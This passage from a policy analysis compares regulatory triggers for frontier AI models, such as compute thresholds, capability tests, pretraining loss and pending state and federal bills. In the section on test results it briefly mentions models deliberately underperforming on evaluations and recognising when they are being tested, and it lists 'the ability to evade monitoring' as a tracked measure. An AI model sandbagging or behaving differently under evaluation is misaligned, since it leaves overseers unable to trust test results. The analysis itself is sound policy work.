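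Deciding which models must be tested is difficult. If a rule covers only models with dangerous abilities, no developer has a duty to find out whether its model has them. If every developer must test, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose developers release 10,000 models in a year, of which 30 are dangerous. A compute threshold selects 200 models, including 20 of the dangerous ones. The test detects 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones.

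| Who takes the test | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 models | 27 | 3 | About 500 |
| The 200 above the threshold | 18 | 12 | 9 |

With the filter, two thirds of the flagged models are dangerous, compared with about one in twenty without it, so a regulator can take each flag seriously. But the filter excludes ten dangerous models before anyone examines them. A lower compute threshold would bring the results closer to those in the first row, and a power to designate individual models could recover some of those still excluded.

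Test results also come after the weights already need protection. The Hugging Face case showed that the tests themselves can do harm. A model may score low because the testers gave it too few tools or too little time, or because it performed worse on purpose. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when they are being evaluated, which would make a reassuring result harder to trust (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

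Developers have run most of these tests themselves. Under SB 53, a large developer also chooses its own thresholds for deciding when a capability could pose a catastrophic risk. California has begun to build an alternative through two bills its governor has signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Qualified outside assessors make a capability trigger more practical, but such a trigger still needs an easier check first to select which models to test.

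### Pretraining loss

Loss is another measure of the model itself, and measuring it takes far fewer resources than running a full set of capability tests. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity, along with other measurements, to set "common limits" on development. Developers would agree not to cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to current monitoring of models' written reasoning.

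Perplexity follows directly from loss:

perplexity = e^L

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average loss per token and e is about 2.72. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when loss on OpenAI's own code reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know which ones. GPT-4o's loss on the same data was about 0.904.

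At the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for OpenAI's models since February 2026, loss would pass through this narrow band in less than seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate. A limit in this range would therefore have to be precise, and developers would have to agree on it well in advance.

Loss has a clear advantage over compute as a trigger. If a developer finds a more efficient way to pre-train a model, the compute figure falls, but the loss still reflects the improvement. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers perplexity much better than compute for this reason. A developer can forecast the loss from smaller runs and measure it as soon as pre-training ends. An outsider with access to the model and a private collection of text could check the loss without learning how the developer trained the model.

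Comparing companies is harder because OpenAI and Anthropic use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose one company splits a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another splits it into 1,250 tokens with an average loss of 0.64. Both have a total loss of 800, so their models predict the file equally well, but only the second is below a limit of 0.68. A regulator could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Several OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal.

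Kaplan raises the more basic objection that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect anything the model learns afterwards. In Anthropic's figures, as oaoage reports them, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of general capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, describes a larger gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, a later reasoning model. Their losses were roughly equal, but they scored 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

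Models with similar losses can also differ in dangerous abilities. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 Low for cybersecurity in early 2025, whereas GPT-5.5 sometimes completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack. A loss threshold would probably either miss GPT-5.5 or raise a false alarm over GPT-4.5.

Kaplan also thinks developers could change the number by organising training or formatting the test differently. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, says it must be easy to make a model's perplexity worse while barely reducing the abilities that matter. A developer might, for example, leave text that resembles the test out of pre-training and add it later. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a developer could trivially sabotage the result on a known set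 of text. A secret test set would help, if the regulator could keep it out of everyone's training data.

Kaplan also worries that developers might respond to a cap on loss by relying more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous, or, as Lorica reports, by using the waiting time to find better training methods. Both worries apply to a limit that stops development, but much less to a trigger that only leads to tests, because a developer gains little by redesigning its training to avoid testing.

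According to oaoage, Anthropic would track several measures together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to the danger Kaplan most wants to avoid, which is recursive self-improvement without human oversight. They are also much harder to reduce to one number that a law could use.

### Proposals pending in December 2026

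California's November 2026 report makes the broadest proposal. It recommends that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies" and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The Governor's announcement lists a power to order an emergency shutdown alongside these recommendations. Such a rule would close the two largest gaps in SB 53 by covering efficient models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and models still in training.

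Taken literally, though, "all AI companies" includes a two-person company that adapts an open-weight model to suggest recipes. Independent testing at every stage would cost it more than the product is worth. The state would need to scale the requirements, perhaps asking most companies for a short declaration and a few for outside tests. It would then still need a trigger to decide which companies belong in which group.

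California may act on the recommendations quickly. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on them from January. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that a bill already proposed, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

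Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53's threshold would remain in force beside any federal one. The proposals differ in which activities they cover.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A release trigger is easy to apply because the developer chooses the date, but it comes too late to prevent an accident during training or internal use. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would cover those stages by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability doesn't require predicting which model will do harm,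 but it can only compensate for a catastrophe afterwards.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum that states could exceed. Hashim and colleagues note that the bill treats recursive self-improvement as a separate category of catastrophic risk, which directs attention to a company's own research as well as its products. TechSpot reports that a more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. The ban would apply based on what a system can do, so its reach would depend on how officials tested for superintelligence before anyone had built it.

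Delay is a risk for any of these bills that relies on a fixed compute threshold. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a threshold that was right on the day the law passed would be nearly five times too high by then.

### Four cases under every trigger

Suppose four separate companies each release one model. The first is a large company that spends heavily on a general model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The second, also large, builds an equally capable frontier model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The third is a small company that distills an open-weight model using 5 × 10^24 FLOP in total. All three models can give substantial help with cyberattacks. The fourth company sells a 7-billion-parameter model that ranks job applicants and favours men, but is no use for cyberattacks.

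A "no" in the first three columns therefore means that the rule misses a catastrophic risk. Colorado's is the only targeted trigger that covers the hiring tool. The distilled model is the hardest to cover because it falls below every size or spending threshold. Designation or a capability test could cover it, but only if someone examines it, ideally before its developer publishes the weights.

| Trigger | Costly general model | Efficient frontier model | Distilled open-weight model | Small hiring tool |
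|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (SB 53, basic duties) | Yes | No | No | No |
| 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue (SB 53, full duties) | Yes | No | No | No |
| 10^25 FLOP or designation (EU systemic risk) | Yes | Yes | Only by designation | No |
| 10^25 FLOP and a large developer (Anthropic's proposal) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The company's yearly spending on AI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tests of dangerous capability | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone tests it | No |
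| Pretraining loss | Probably | Probably, unless its ability comes mainly from reinforcement learning | Probably not | No |
| Use in consequential decisions (Colorado) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Baseline standards for all AI companies (California's November 2026 report) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the state can find the company | Yes |
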